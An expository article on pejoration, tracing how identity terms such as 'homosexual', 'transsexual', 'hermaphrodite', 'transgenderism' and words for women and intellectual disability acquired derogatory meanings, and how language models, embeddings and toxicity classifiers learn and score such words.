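# Pejoration: How Neutral Identity Terms Become Derogatory, and What This Means for Language Models

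## What pejoration is

Pejoration happens when a word takes on negative associations or a negative meaning. It is an ordinary part of the history of any language, and it often affects identity terms, the words that name people by a group they belong to. The English word "homosexual", for example, began as a technical term. When Ralph Blumenthal covered a gay rights march for the New York Times in 1972, the paper's stylebook required "homosexual" instead of "gay", and the headline read "March Is Staged By Homosexuals", according to *Too Gay for the Times* (2011), published in the magazine Out. The American advocacy group GLAAD now lists "homosexual" in its *Media Reference Guide* as an outdated clinical term that many gay people find derogatory. According to the guide, the New York Times, the Associated Press and the Washington Post all restrict the word's use.

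The word refers to the same people as it did in 1972, so its decline raises the questions of what changed and how a language model will treat the word if it is trained on texts from before and after the change.

A word's denotation is what it refers to, and its connotation is the attitudes and associations it also carries. The logician Gottlob Frege illustrated the difference with "dog" and "cur", which refer to the same animals, though "cur" adds something like disgust. Frege took this "colouring" to be a matter of private association. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives a common objection: a slur, meaning a word that names a group and conventionally conveys contempt for its members, stays offensive even when the speaker feels affection for the group, so the contempt cannot depend on one person's feelings. Aaron (2010), in *An Awkward Companion*, a study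 of the word "lame", likewise treats connotations as associations that a speech community shares. Pejoration therefore requires more than one reader's dislike of a word.

In *It Befalls Words to Fall Down*, Borkowska and Kleparski (2007) define pejoration as a change in which a word comes to express negative values that were not part of its earlier meaning. They say this happens when a word gains a negative element or loses a positive one. The negative element may concern morals, behaviour, appearance or social rank. "Wench", for example, fell in social rank. It goes back to an Old English word for a child of either sex, narrowed to girls, and by the 16th century meant a young woman of rustic or working-class origin.

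Amelioration is the opposite of pejoration. A word loses negative associations or gains positive ones, as when "nice" changed from "foolish" to "pleasant". "Boor" moved the other way, from "peasant" to "unmannered person". *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026), a critique of a standard test for software that detects changes of meaning, gives both examples and classes such changes as shifts in connotation or valence (how positive or negative a word or passage is).

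Borkowska and Kleparski quote an older definition from the linguist Robert Stevick, in which pejoration is a change in speakers' attitude to the thing named, from favourable to unfavourable. This definition fits "homosexual" badly, because newspapers that dropped the word went on writing about the same people as "gay". A definition of pejoration has to allow for the fact that attitudes to a word can change separately from attitudes to the people it names.

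### Three kinds of change

In the simplest kind of pejoration, a word's denotation stays the same while its connotation gets worse. "Homosexual" is an example. Any reader still understands the 1972 headline, but the historian George Chauncey said the word now "has the ring of 'colored'", in a remark that History News Network's *George Chauncey* reprinted from the New York Times. A bad connotation can also affect one form of a word much more than a closely related form. NLGJA, an American association of LGBTQ+ journalists, advises against "homosexual" for people in its *Stylebook on LGBTQ+ Terminology* but accepts "homosexuality" as the noun for same-sex attraction.

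Other words acquire a second, derogatory sense and keep the first. "Snowflake" has named a flake of snow since the early 18th century. According to Merriam-Webster's *No, 'Snowflake' as a Slang Term Did Not Begin with 'Fight Club'*, people later applied it to young adults supposedly too convinced of their own uniqueness, a use that very likely goes back to a line in Chuck Palahniuk's 1996 novel *Fight Club*. Around the 2016 US elections, it became a political insult for anyone seen as fragile.

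Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, call this pattern polysemy retention (polysemy means that a word has several senses). They searched 21,263 entries in nine lists of abusive vocabulary for words that had both a neutral and a derogatory dictionary sense and appeared in both American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. Sorting by language models and a manual review left 19 words, including "snowflake", with a total of 73 neutral and 44 derogatory senses. These are clear cases, not a complete list. Each model's lists from repeated runs overlapped by only about 20 percent on average, so the researchers pooled ten runs per model and kept the words that both models had found. All 19 words changed for the worse, which the researchers attribute to comparing restrained newspapers with online posts largely from extremist forums.

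"Gay" meant "cheerful" before it acquired the meaning "homosexual", around 1934 according to the Oxford English Dictionary as cited by Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*. Later, young speakers began to use it for "bad". When a BBC presenter did so, the broadcaster's governors ruled that "gay" now meant "lame" or "rubbish" among young people and need not insult gay people. That ruling is open to dispute because the word also names a group of people.

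Some words narrow until only the insulting sense remains. "Hussy" is a worn-down form of "housewife", and the Dictionary of the Older Scottish Tongue's *Hussy* (1963) records it in that neutral sense from about 1420. In a Scots proverb recorded in 1598, "ane evil hussie", the adjective still expresses the blame. The first derogatory example in the Oxford English Dictionary dates from 1647, according to Grammarphobia's *From "housewife" to "hussy"* (2016). "Housewife" itself had a disreputable sense from the mid-16th century, and speakers seem to have begun pronouncing its first syllable as "house" to distinguish the respectable meaning. By 1811, Grose's entry *Hussy*, in a dictionary of slang, described the word as "now always used as a term of reproach".

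"Hussy" must once have had a good and a bad sense at the same time, as "snowflake" does now. Aaron cites a general rule from the linguists Elizabeth Traugott and Richard Dasher that a word changing from meaning A to meaning B has both meanings for a time, and only sometimes loses A. So "snowflake" could keep its good sense, although "hussy" did not.

### "Lame" and the group behind it

Aaron used "lame", which first meant physically impaired and now mostly means feeble or inept, to test whether a word's later sense stays tied to the group the word once named. Aaron collected the word's occurrences in TIME magazine from 1923 to 2006 and in the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word sample of British English that ends in 1993. After excluding "lame duck" and the name of a cloth, Aaron had 617 cases. For each, Aaron noted what the word described (a man, a horse, an excuse) and any other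 description of the same thing within 25 words on either side.

In TIME, bodily uses of "lame" fell from 71 percent of the unambiguous cases in the 1920s to 8 percent in the 2000s, with bodily and newer uses equally common in the 1960s. The surrounding vocabulary changed much less. Writers used "lame" with words for weakness, small size, uselessness and unpleasant character when describing disabled people, and with much the same words when describing films, jokes and explanations. Aaron concludes that what writers habitually associated with disabled people became the meaning of the newer sense. In a note, Aaron classes this as pejoration from a neutral word with probable negative connotations to one with a negative denotation.

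The history of "lame" supports the same conclusion. English speakers had called arguments and excuses lame since the 14th century, but the first recorded use of the word for a socially inept or gullible person dates from 1942. Aaron knows of no linguistic reason for the delay and suggests that the stigma of impairment kept speakers from applying the figurative sense to people.

The evidence for the inherited associations is weaker than the evidence for the change of use. Only about a quarter of the cases had a relevant description nearby, and Aaron sorted these into fields by personal judgement. The pattern could also be explained by the obvious likeness between a leg that does not work and an argument that does not work, which even a writer with no opinion of disabled people might use.

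Aaron thinks that for young people in the late 20th century, the newer sense of "lame" almost certainly had nothing to do with disability. A writer on one website objected to "that's so gay" because it equates being gay with being "stupid or lame", apparently without noticing that "lame" could also insult a group. Many disability advocates condemn the word in any sense. So a sense can still offend members of a group after most speakers have stopped associating it with them. Aaron did not study "gay", but the comparison weakens the BBC governors' position. The bodily sense of "lame" had become rare by the 2000s, whereas "gay" is still the everyday word for the group, and few people who use it to mean "bad" can be unaware of that.

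### Neighbouring ideas and older classifications

Taboo is a social ban on saying a word or naming a subject, and it does not require contempt. A divine name can be taboo without being an insult, and any newspaper can print the insult "hussy" because it isn't taboo. A euphemism is a milder expression that speakers use in place of a tabooed one. Borkowska and Kleparski report that the linguist Stephen Ullmann described euphemism as a veil over sacred and dangerous things as well as indecent ones. Euphemism is a choice between two words at one moment, while pejoration is a change in a single word over time. A euphemism can itself become derogatory and need replacing, a cycle that linguists call the euphemism treadmill.

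Words that began as insults, such as "dimwit", have not undergone pejoration. "Idiot" has, because it once meant a private person. Slurs include both kinds of word, and we cannot tell which kind a slur is from its force today. Some slurs also change in the other direction through reclamation, in which members of the targeted group use the word to express pride, solidarity or defiance, as gay men and lesbians did with "queer".

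Historical linguists have classified changes of meaning in several ways, and pejoration does not fit neatly into most of them. In Borkowska and Kleparski's survey, Hermann Paul (1880) represents the logical approach, which sorts changes into widening, narrowing and transfer. Ullmann (1957) focused on the bond between a name and its sense. He separated changes due to innovation from those due to conservatism, where speakers keep a word while the thing it names changes. Michel Bréal (1897) took a psychological approach and attributed words' tendency to take on worse meanings largely to the wish to veil disagreeable ideas. Borkowska and Kleparski treat pejoration and amelioration as a separate class based on evaluation.

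It is more useful to treat pejoration as separate from changes such as narrowing and metaphor, because a word can then be classed as undergoing both. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English, classifies "bum" as both pejoration and narrowing, and "gay" as both pejoration and metaphor. Scholars disagree about how common pejoration is. Borkowska and Kleparski hold that it far outnumbers amelioration, but George McKnight argued in 1925 that the two roughly balance.

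### How programs learn words, and how researchers score them

A language model is a program that predicts words. In training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After many repetitions, the model gives "excuse" a high probability after "the senator offered a lame", and "horse" a low one. Nobody gives the model definitions, so whatever it learns about a word's connotation comes from the words that appear around it, the same kind of evidence that Aaron gathered by hand.

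A model first learns from a large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, before its developers train it further on selected examples. Franzese and colleagues warn that models whose pretraining corpus is mostly recent web pages tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. In one step of their work, they therefore hid the word from the model and showed it only the dictionary definitions.

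A language model represents a word as a word embedding, a list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word occurs. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, words that people use in similar ways lie close together. Older, "static" embeddings give each word a single list, so the weather sense and the insult sense of "snowflake" share one point. Newer models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a new list each time a word occurs.

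Oda and colleagues made these lists readable by training a converter from BERT's 768 numbers to 65 features with plain names such as Happy, Harm and Unpleasant. For each word, they averaged the features over American texts from the 1910s and from the 2000s, then subtracted the earlier average from the later one. For "terrific", which once meant "causing terror", Pleasant and Happy rose while Harm and Fearful fell. The subtraction can reveal pejoration in the same way. It works less well when a word keeps its old sense, because an insulting sense that accounts for one use in fifty barely changes the average.

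A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text for abuse, hate or offensiveness. It typically learns from examples that people have labelled, and a website can hide or review any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A blocklist is a cruder tool, a list of words that software uses to remove or flag any text containing one of them. Both produce false positives, which are harmless texts that the software flags as harmful, such as a weather report with "snowflake" in it.

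Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are abusive, and that a classifier flags 120, of which 80 are abusive and 40 are false positives. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that deserved it, is 80/120, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of abusive comments that it caught, is 80/100, or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers often compute F1 for each category and average the results to get the macro F1. Franzese and colleagues cite an experiment by Komal Florio's group in which the macro F1 of hate speech models dropped by more than 10 to 15 percent on texts written long before or after their training data. F1 doesn't show which comments a model misclassifies, and this matters for identity terms. If all 40 false positives were comments in which gay people mentioned being gay, F1 would still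 be 0.73.

The labels need checking too, since they come from people who may disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each label 10 of 100 comments abusive and agree on 88 of the 100. Random labeling in those proportions would produce 82 percent agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.06/0.18, or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance. A low kappa may result from careless work or vague instructions. When a word is undergoing pejoration, it may also result from careful annotators knowing the word with different connotations.

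## How words for sexuality and gender changed standing

### "Homosexual" as a reformer's word and a diagnosis

"Homosexual" began as a word used to defend the people it named. The Hungarian writer Karl Maria Kertbeny used it in a letter of 6 May 1868 to Karl Heinrich Ulrichs, who campaigned against German laws on sex between men. This is the first known use of both "homosexual" and "heterosexual", according to OutHistory's *1868, May 6*, which draws on a book by the historian Jonathan Ned Katz. A year later, Kertbeny published "homosexual" in a political tract against Paragraph 143 of Prussian law. He argued that homosexuality was inborn, unchangeable and a normal variation (Drescher 2015, *Out of DSM*). *Kertbeny's 'Homosexuality' and the Language of Nationalism* points out that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, he was not a physician and did not intend to create a medical vocabulary.

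Psychiatrists adopted the word "homosexual" but rejected the argument. In *Psychopathia Sexualis* (1886), Richard von Krafft-Ebing described homosexuality as a "degenerative" disorder. He agreed that people might be born with the disposition, but regarded it as a congenital disease. Drescher credits him with spreading both the term and this view among doctors and scientists. By 1915, "homosexual" had mostly replaced "sexual inversion" in psychiatric writing, according to EBSCO's *Westphal Advocates Medical Treatment for Sexual Inversion*.

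English speakers therefore got the word from medicine. Biryukova (2021), in *The Semantics of Homosexual Nominations*, credits it to Charles Gilbert Chaddock, who translated Krafft-Ebing, but his translation came out in 1893, long after Kertbeny's letter. The word's first known use in print in the United States was in May 1892, in an article on "sexual perversion" by James Kiernan, a Chicago doctor. According to OutHistory's *1892, May*, the article also contains the first known American use of "heterosexual", again as the name of a perversion. Kiernan used it for people who desired both sexes and sought pleasure without reproduction. "Heterosexual" kept an abnormal meaning in middle-class culture into the 1920s and then became the neutral word for the majority, so a word that starts as the name of a disorder can lose that association.

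"Homosexual" remained a clinical term. Sigmund Freud thought homosexuality came from arrested development and wrote that it "cannot be classified as an illness", but most psychoanalysts of the next generation disagreed. Their view was influential in 1952, when the first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM) classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The second edition, in 1968, reclassified it as a "sexual deviation".

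Researchers who studied people outside clinics and prisons got different results. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual controls, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay men. According to Drescher, American psychiatrists mostly ignored such work until gay activists disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The association's committee on diagnoses then had to consider what a mental disorder is. Robert Spitzer, who chaired a subcommittee on the question, concluded that homosexuality, unlike almost all the other disorders, did not regularly cause distress or a general impairment in functioning. In December 1973 the association's board voted to remove it from the manual. Psychoanalysts who objected petitioned for a referendum, in which 58 percent of 10,000 voting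 members upheld the decision.

The diagnosis disappeared in stages. The association first replaced it with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who found their same-sex attraction distressing, and then with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", which it dropped in 1987. The World Health Organization later took a similar path. Its 1990 disease classification, the ICD-10, no longer listed homosexuality as such but included "ego-dystonic sexual orientation", as *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* recounts. The current ICD-11 has no such category.

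GLAAD's *Glossary of Terms* advises against "homosexual" because of the word's clinical history, which GLAAD says anti-LGBTQ activists use to suggest that gay people are diseased or disordered. On this account, the word kept its association with illness after homosexuality was no longer an official diagnosis.

Style guides disagree about which forms of "homosexual" to avoid. The Associated Press advises against it as a noun but accepts "homosexuality" as an umbrella term, according to Washington University in St. Louis. GLAAD also rejects "homosexual" as an adjective, except in direct quotations. The American Psychological Association, which is separate from the American Psychiatric Association, advises its authors against "homosexuality" as well. NLGJA allows the older terms in stories about scientific research that uses them.

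### "Gay", "queer" and "bisexual"

Biryukova's dictionary evidence shows "gay" in use for a prostitute between 1825 and 1885, and for a homosexual from 1935. "Tart" and "queen" also referred to women who sold sex before they referred to gay men. Gay people chose the word "gay" despite its older sense. The novelist Edmund White attributed its growing popularity to its lack of explicit reference to sexual activity, according to National Geographic's *From LGBT to LGBTQIA*. Gay men and lesbians already preferred the term by 1968, when the activist Franklin Kameny coined the slogan "Gay is Good", as The Fight's *The Media* (2014) reports.

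Newspapers accepted "gay" much later. In NLGJA's *When 'Gay' Was Verboten at the New York Times* (2011), Ralph Blumenthal recalls telling an editor, when he covered the early marches for the Times, that the marchers "call themselves gays". He remembers the phrase "homosexual march" sounding leaden and disapproving even then, but he wrote this about four decades afterwards, and the word's later decline may have influenced his memory. In 1976, the paper's publisher and executive editor banned "gay", according to a former Times reporter quoted by the blogger Currier. Allan Siegal, an assistant managing editor, lifted the ban by memo in June 1987, more than 13 years after the psychiatrists' vote.

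The later use of "gay" to mean "bad" has not displaced the neutral sense. GLAAD and NLGJA both recommend the adjective, and their cautions concern grammar and scope. NLGJA prefers "Juan is gay" to "Juan is a gay", and GLAAD avoids "gay community" because the phrase leaves out other members of the LGBTQ community. Some African Americans instead use "same-gender loving", a term the activist Cleo Manago coined in the 1990s. According to GLAAD, they regard "gay" and "lesbian" as white identities, an objection that does not depend on either word being an insult.

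"Queer" went from an insult to an accepted name, but only for some speakers. It meant "strange" for centuries. Biryukova dates its use for gay people to 1914, although the Marquess of Queensberry used the phrase "Snob Queers" in an 1894 letter. She groups it with "odd" and "peculiar", which she thinks speakers intended as euphemisms. It became a common insult in the 20th century. In 1990, activists in New York founded Queer Nation, and the scholar Teresa de Lauretis organised a conference called "Queer Theory". Universities and community organisations soon took up the word.

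Whether "queer" is acceptable still depends on who uses it and about whom. The Associated Press accepts the word for people and organisations that use it for themselves, while the New York Times manual treats it as an offensive slur with a limited exception, according to Columbia Journalism Review. GLAAD says that younger people in particular use it, often because they find "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual" too limiting, and warns that not everyone accepts it, even within the LGBTQ community. Someone who grew up hearing the word as an insult can therefore find a sentence hostile that a student would find ordinary.

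"Bisexual" comes from the same scientific vocabulary as "homosexual", but its standing has changed much less. Naturalists used it for organisms with both male and female organs, and Freud used it for a tendency that he believed everyone was born with. GLAAD and NLGJA now treat it as a standard term, though its definition has changed. GLAAD tells writers not to define it as "attracted to men and women" and prefers a definition based on attraction to more than one gender. Bisexual people face prejudice, including the belief that their orientation is "just a phase", but the word has kept its standing. This counts against the idea that prejudice towards a group always makes the group's name derogatory.

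### "Transvestite", "transsexual" and "transgender"

Magnus Hirschfeld, a German physician, coined "transvestite" in 1910. He applied it to a wide range of people, including some who wanted to live as another sex. Drescher describes him as openly homosexual and a leader of the German movement for homosexual rights, so this word, like Kertbeny's, came from a sympathiser. The Trans Journalists Association's *Stylebook and Coverage Guide* now calls "transvestite" a medical term that is widely considered offensive.

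The replacement, "cross-dresser", covers fewer people. The transgender section of GLAAD's *Glossary of Terms* says it typically refers to men who occasionally wear women's clothes and do not wish to transition. Calling a transgender woman a "cross-dresser" is offensive because it treats her as a man in a costume. The Trans Journalists Association describes the related Spanish word "travesti" as a former slur that has become a gender identity with deep political roots in Argentina and across Latin America, and warns against translating it as "transgender woman".

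David Cauldwell, an American doctor, introduced "transsexual" into English medical writing in 1949, and Harry Benjamin's book *The Transsexual Phenomenon* (1966) made it widely known. It usually meant someone who wanted to change their body as well as their social role. The third edition of the DSM (1980) included a diagnosis of "transsexualism", which the fourth (1994) replaced with "gender identity disorder". The March 2012 revision of Trans Pride Canada's *Style Guide* (2009) advised against that name because it labels people as "disordered". In 2013, the fifth edition of the DSM renamed the diagnosis "gender dysphoria" and changed its criteria.

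Psychiatrists decided that homosexuality was not a disorder and eventually removed every diagnosis based on it, but they kept a diagnosis for transgender people under a new name, partly because many patients need one. GLAAD reports that some transgender advocates want gender dysphoria to stay in the manual because insurers may otherwise refuse to pay for treatment. The ICD-11 makes a different compromise by listing "gender incongruence" under sexual health instead of mental health.

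Outside medicine, "transgender" replaced "transsexual". According to National Geographic, historians have traced "transgender" to a 1965 psychology textbook, and activists such as Virginia Prince popularised it. In the 1990s it became an umbrella term for people whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth, whether or not they want medical treatment. GLAAD compares the transgender community's rejection of "transsexual" to gay people's and lesbians' rejection of "homosexual". In October 2017, the Associated Press tweeted that journalists should avoid "transsexual", The Washington Times (2017) reported.

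The parallel is imperfect because "gay" and "homosexual" name much the same people, whereas "transgender" covers more people than "transsexual" did. Someone who has transitioned medically may want a word for that experience. In a glossary, City, University of London says that some people who have transitioned still prefer "transsexual" and recommends using it as an adjective for them. The Trans Journalists Association calls it a niche term used within the community and notes that some people find it outdated or offensive. NLGJA calls it obsolete but accepts it for people who prefer it. Britain's Equality Act 2010 still refers to "transsexual persons".

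Age and class also affect which words people accept. In a style guide on writing about transgender people, the Radical Copyeditor (2017) warns trans readers with more education or money against policing the words other trans people use, including elders. The writer Julia Serano objects to eliminating words at all, because many have both disparaging and useful senses.

The form "transgendered" fell out of favour although its meaning did not change. NLGJA now calls it offensive because it implies that something must have happened to make a person transgender. GLAAD adds that nobody would say "gayed" or "lesbianed". The grammatical argument is weak, since "left-handed" and "blue-eyed" do not imply that anything happened to anyone. City's glossary advises against "transsexual" as a noun but uses "transgendered people" in its definition of transphobia. The "-ed" ending probably offends now because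 readers associate it with writers who have not kept up with the community's usage, or do not care to.

### "Hermaphrodite", "intersex" and "disorders of sex development"

"Hermaphrodite" comes from Hermaphroditus, the child of Hermes and Aphrodite in Greek myth, whose body merged with a nymph's. Nineteenth-century doctors used the word for people whose sexual anatomy was not clearly male or female. They also applied it to minds. In 1892, Kiernan attributed desire for both sexes to "psychical hermaphroditism", assuming that feelings themselves were male or female.

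Biologists still use "hermaphrodite" neutrally for snails and earthworms, but it is no longer a respectable word for people. Trans Pride Canada calls it "defamatory and obsolete". The University of Wisconsin–Madison, citing the Associated Press and GLAAD, calls it outdated and derogatory. NLGJA makes an exception for anyone who identifies with the word, and asks reporters to explain that the person prefers it. Unlike "homosexual", the word keeps a respectable use alongside the insulting one because biologists apply it to other species.

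The biologist Richard Goldschmidt introduced "intersex" in the 1910s in his work on moths, and doctors later applied it to people. The word became a community name in the 1990s. Activists founded the Intersex Society of North America in 1993 and, with some irony, called their newsletter *Hermaphrodites with Attitude*.

Doctors then replaced the term in their own field. Specialists in children's hormonal conditions proposed "disorders of sex development", or DSD, at a meeting in Chicago in 2005 and published the proposal in 2006. They wanted one precise label for a large set of conditions and considered "intersex" and terms built on "hermaphrodite" confusing and potentially insulting to patients. The Intersex Society supported the change, partly in the hope of better medical care. Other intersex people objected to being told they had a disorder, the same complaint Trans Pride Canada made about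 "gender identity disorder".

One response to objections to the word "disorders" was to keep the abbreviation DSD and change its first word to "differences". NLGJA accepts "differences in sex development" in clinical contexts but advises against "disorders", on the grounds that some intersex people and doctors consider these natural variations. The Trans Journalists Association says some intersex people use DSD for themselves and others reject it. Journalists usually use "intersex", though both associations tell them not to apply it to people who don't use it themselves. A person with one of these conditions may regard it as a medical fact with no bearing on their identity.

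### "Transgenderism"

The word "transgender" goes back to "transgenderism", a term the psychiatrist John Oliven used in his 1965 textbook *Sexual Hygiene and Pathology*. He offered it as an improvement on "transsexualism", which he thought misleading because the condition was mainly about gender, not sexuality. Some clinicians continued to use "transgenderism" in this way. *Using the Generic Model of Psychotherapy to Develop a Culturally-Sensitive Approach*, a 2020 paper on treating patients from sexual and gender minorities, uses the term in a sympathetic account of how psychiatry stopped regarding such people as ill.

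By then, opponents of transgender rights had also taken up the word. In March 2023, the commentator Michael Knowles told the Conservative Political Action Conference in the United States that "transgenderism must be eradicated from public life entirely". Rolling Stone reported in a headline that he had called for the eradication of transgender people. After Knowles threatened several news outlets with libel suits, the magazine changed "Transgender People" to "Transgenderism" in the headline (Goetsch, 2023, *What the CPAC speaker meant when he said 'transgenderism must be eradicated'*).

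The two headlines reflect a dispute about what "transgenderism" means. If it means a doctrine, a speaker can demand its removal from public life and deny threatening anyone, but if it means being transgender, as it did for Oliven and the psychotherapists, the demand concerns people. The Trans Journalists Association rejects the word because "-ism" implies that a person's gender is a political philosophy, and recommends "transness" or "being transgender". The suffix alone cannot explain the problem, since "lesbianism" and "albinism" do not name philosophies. "Transgenderism" became a problem as different people began using it for different purposes.

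Style guides soon advised against the word. Religion Unplugged's *Evolving Journalism Doctrines* reported in 2023 that the Associated Press had ruled it out. NLGJA calls it offensive, and GLAAD says that anti-transgender activists use it to reduce people to a condition or a dangerous ideology. A reader in 2026 who finds the word in a clinical paper from a few years earlier should therefore not assume that the author was hostile.

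### Words for women

The linguist Muriel Schulz argued in *The Semantic Derogation of Woman* (1975) that English words for women become derogatory more often than words for men, and in a more sexual way. On Schulz's account, a neutral or even flattering word for a girl or woman gradually acquires negative implications and often ends as a sexual insult. Schulz considered whether such words began as euphemisms or picked up negative associations from what they named, but thought men's prejudice was the main cause.

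The best-known evidence comes from paired words for women and men, where only the woman's word took on a sexual or demeaning sense. "Master" and "mistress" both once named a person in authority, but "mistress" came to mean a woman in a sexual relationship with a married man. In 2020, the Associated Press told journalists to replace "mistress" with "companion", "friend" or "lover". "Madam" was a title of respect that by the 19th century also named a woman who ran a brothel, while "sir" stayed respectable. "Spinster" first named a woman who spun thread. It became the legal term for an unmarried woman in the 17th century, and by the early 18th it suggested a woman nobody had wanted to marry. "Bachelor" has little of that pitying sense. The registrars of England and Wales replaced both words with "single" in marriage records in 2005, although only "spinster" had become embarrassing.

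Schulz also counted more than 500 synonyms for "prostitute" in a large historical dictionary of slang, and only 65 for a man who visits prostitutes. This shows how much effort speakers have put into insulting women, but many of the 500 were insults from the start, so the count is weak evidence of how often neutral words become derogatory.

Words for men have declined as well. "Knave" once meant a boy, and "villain" a farm worker. These examples, like "boor", suggest that low rank might explain the pattern better than sex does. But rank cannot explain "mistress" and "madam", because both named women of some standing. That contrast is the strongest part of Schulz's case. The pattern has exceptions, since "lady" is still polite, "madam" survives as a form of address, and "Mrs" and "Miss", both short for "mistress", never became insults.

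Words for homosexuality complicate the thesis further. Biryukova found far more terms, many of them contemptuous, for gay men than for lesbians, and follows earlier work in attributing the gap to laws that punished men while society often overlooked women. "Lesbian", which dates from the 1870s in this sense, displaced "tribade" and "Sapphist" and is still the preferred term. Although gay men have attracted more insults, a large share of these compare them to women, through girls' names, words for effeminacy or, as with "tart", words for prostitutes. This fits Schulz's view that the contempt was for women in the first place.

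Schulz argued mainly from chosen examples, which cannot show that words for women decline more often than words for men. A fair test would take words for both from a dictionary without regard to their later history, match them for rank and age, and count how many declined. Words that stayed neutral, such as "sister" and "daughter", would then count as much as "hussy". Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that words for women, when they decline, are especially likely to acquire a sexual meaning.

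### What the cases share

Kertbeny, Hirschfeld and Oliven all meant to describe people more fairly or accurately than their contemporaries did, but their terms "homosexual", "transvestite" and "transgenderism" are now all on lists of terms to avoid. A medical past did not always make a word unacceptable, since "heterosexual" and "bisexual" have one too and are still accepted.

The histories better fit the idea that a word loses standing when a rival term is available. "Homosexual" lost ground to "gay", "transsexual" to "transgender", and "hermaphrodite" to "intersex". Once members of a group have a name they prefer, a writer who uses the old one appears uninformed or unfriendly, which makes the old word more negative. "Bisexual" has had no such rival, because "pansexual" is used alongside it and many people use both. This is at most a hypothesis, since it rests on a handful of words that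 people discuss precisely because they changed. It also doesn't explain why the group wanted a new name.

In most of these cases, a word's acceptability depends partly on whether it is used as a noun or an adjective. Guides object to the nouns "homosexuals", "a gay", "a transgender" and "a transsexual" but accept at least some of the matching adjectives, perhaps because a noun presents one trait as the whole person. "Lesbian" is an exception, since GLAAD and NLGJA both accept it as a noun.

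The cases differ most in who brought about the change. Gay activists pushed reluctant newspapers to use "gay", doctors introduced DSD over the objections of some of the people it described, and opponents of transgender rights did much to give "transgenderism" its negative connotations. A community can also reject a term it recently used. GLAAD notes that transgender and nonbinary people briefly used "preferred pronouns", then dropped the phrase because it made their pronouns sound optional.

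## Why words for stigmatised groups get worse

Competition from a new term can explain why an old one loses standing, but not why people wanted a new term. Scholars have proposed two main explanations for the decline of group names. In the contamination account, people's contempt for a group spreads to its name. In the selection account, people who switch to a new name tend to be friendlier to the group than those who keep the old one, so the old name becomes a sign of hostility. Both processes can affect the same word, but the two accounts lead to different predictions about which words decline and when.

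### Contamination and the euphemism treadmill

*The Euphemism Treadmill* (Pinker, 2024) describes how people invent polite words for distasteful things, but the new words become tainted by what they name, so people have to invent more. The psychologist Steven Pinker first published the essay in the New York Times in 1994. For example, "garbage collection" became "sanitation" and then "environmental services". He concludes that "concepts, not words, are in charge". Wiktionary's entry *euphemism treadmill* credits Pinker with the term but notes that Sharon Henderson Taylor had written of a "euphemism cycle" in 1974.

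Applied to a group of people, the argument runs like this:

1. Many speakers look down on the group.
2. Speakers learn a word's connotation partly from what others say about the people it names, so contempt for the group attaches to the name.
3. Speakers who want to be polite notice the bad connotation and adopt a new name without it.
4. The new name refers to the same people, and the general opinion of them has not changed.
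5. The new name therefore acquires the same connotation, and polite speakers need another.

If every step holds, the cycle lasts as long as the contempt does.

The linguists Keith Allan and Kate Burridge turned this into a general law, "bad connotations drive out good", modelled on the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. According to Burridge's *Euphemism and Language Change*, the change happens between generations. Adults choose a euphemism because it is indirect, but their children learn it as the plain name for the thing. "Senile" once meant "belonging to old age", and Samuel Johnson's dictionary has the phrase "a senile maturity of judgment". "Geriatric" began in the 1920s as a neutral medical adjective and had become contemptuous in everyday speech by the 1960s.

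Burridge also cites experiments that the psychologist Charles Osgood published in 1957. Osgood's team asked people to rate words and phrases on seven-point scales between opposites such as good and bad. Burridge takes the results to confirm that an unfavourable element in a phrase tends to dominate how people interpret what surrounds it. That would help explain why bad associations spread more easily than good ones, but the experiments measured reactions at one moment and did not track changes over decades.

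The linguist John McWhorter accepts and defends the cycle. In passages quoted in Language Hat's blog post *McWhorter on The Euphemism Treadmill*, he says that "crippled" began as a sympathetic term, that "handicapped" replaced it, and that "disabled" is now going the same way. He thinks speakers can change their words faster than their opinions, so euphemisms need regular renewal. Some blog readers doubted that renaming achieves anything if the stigma returns. Others replied that people who find a word hurtful are better off without it, even if their children will need to replace the new one. Both sides could be right, because a new name can spare people an insult without improving anyone's opinion of them.

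The argument is weakest where it moves from disliking a thing to avoiding its name. In *Exactly what is it that we cannot say?*, a review of Allan and Burridge's book *Forbidden Words*, Harris objects that people do not automatically avoid the words for taboo things. Most people fear death, for example, yet newspapers print the word every day. Contempt may be necessary for contamination, but something else must determine which words become contaminated.

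### The clinical terms for intellectual disability

The names for intellectual disability are a common example of the treadmill. Doctors once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as grades of intelligence, from lowest to highest. Stollznow (2020), in *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill*, reports that "mentally handicapped" replaced them and developed negative connotations in the 1960s. Doctors also introduced "mental retardation" in the mid-20th century, for people with an IQ below 70 and limited social and practical skills. "Retarded" and "retard" became strong insults almost immediately. Speakers later used the ending "-tard" to form insults for people without a disability, such as political opponents. "Special" was meant to be positive, but critics found it patronising, and it soon developed negative connotations too. In 2010, the US Congress replaced "mental retardation" with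 "intellectual disability" in federal health, education and labour law.

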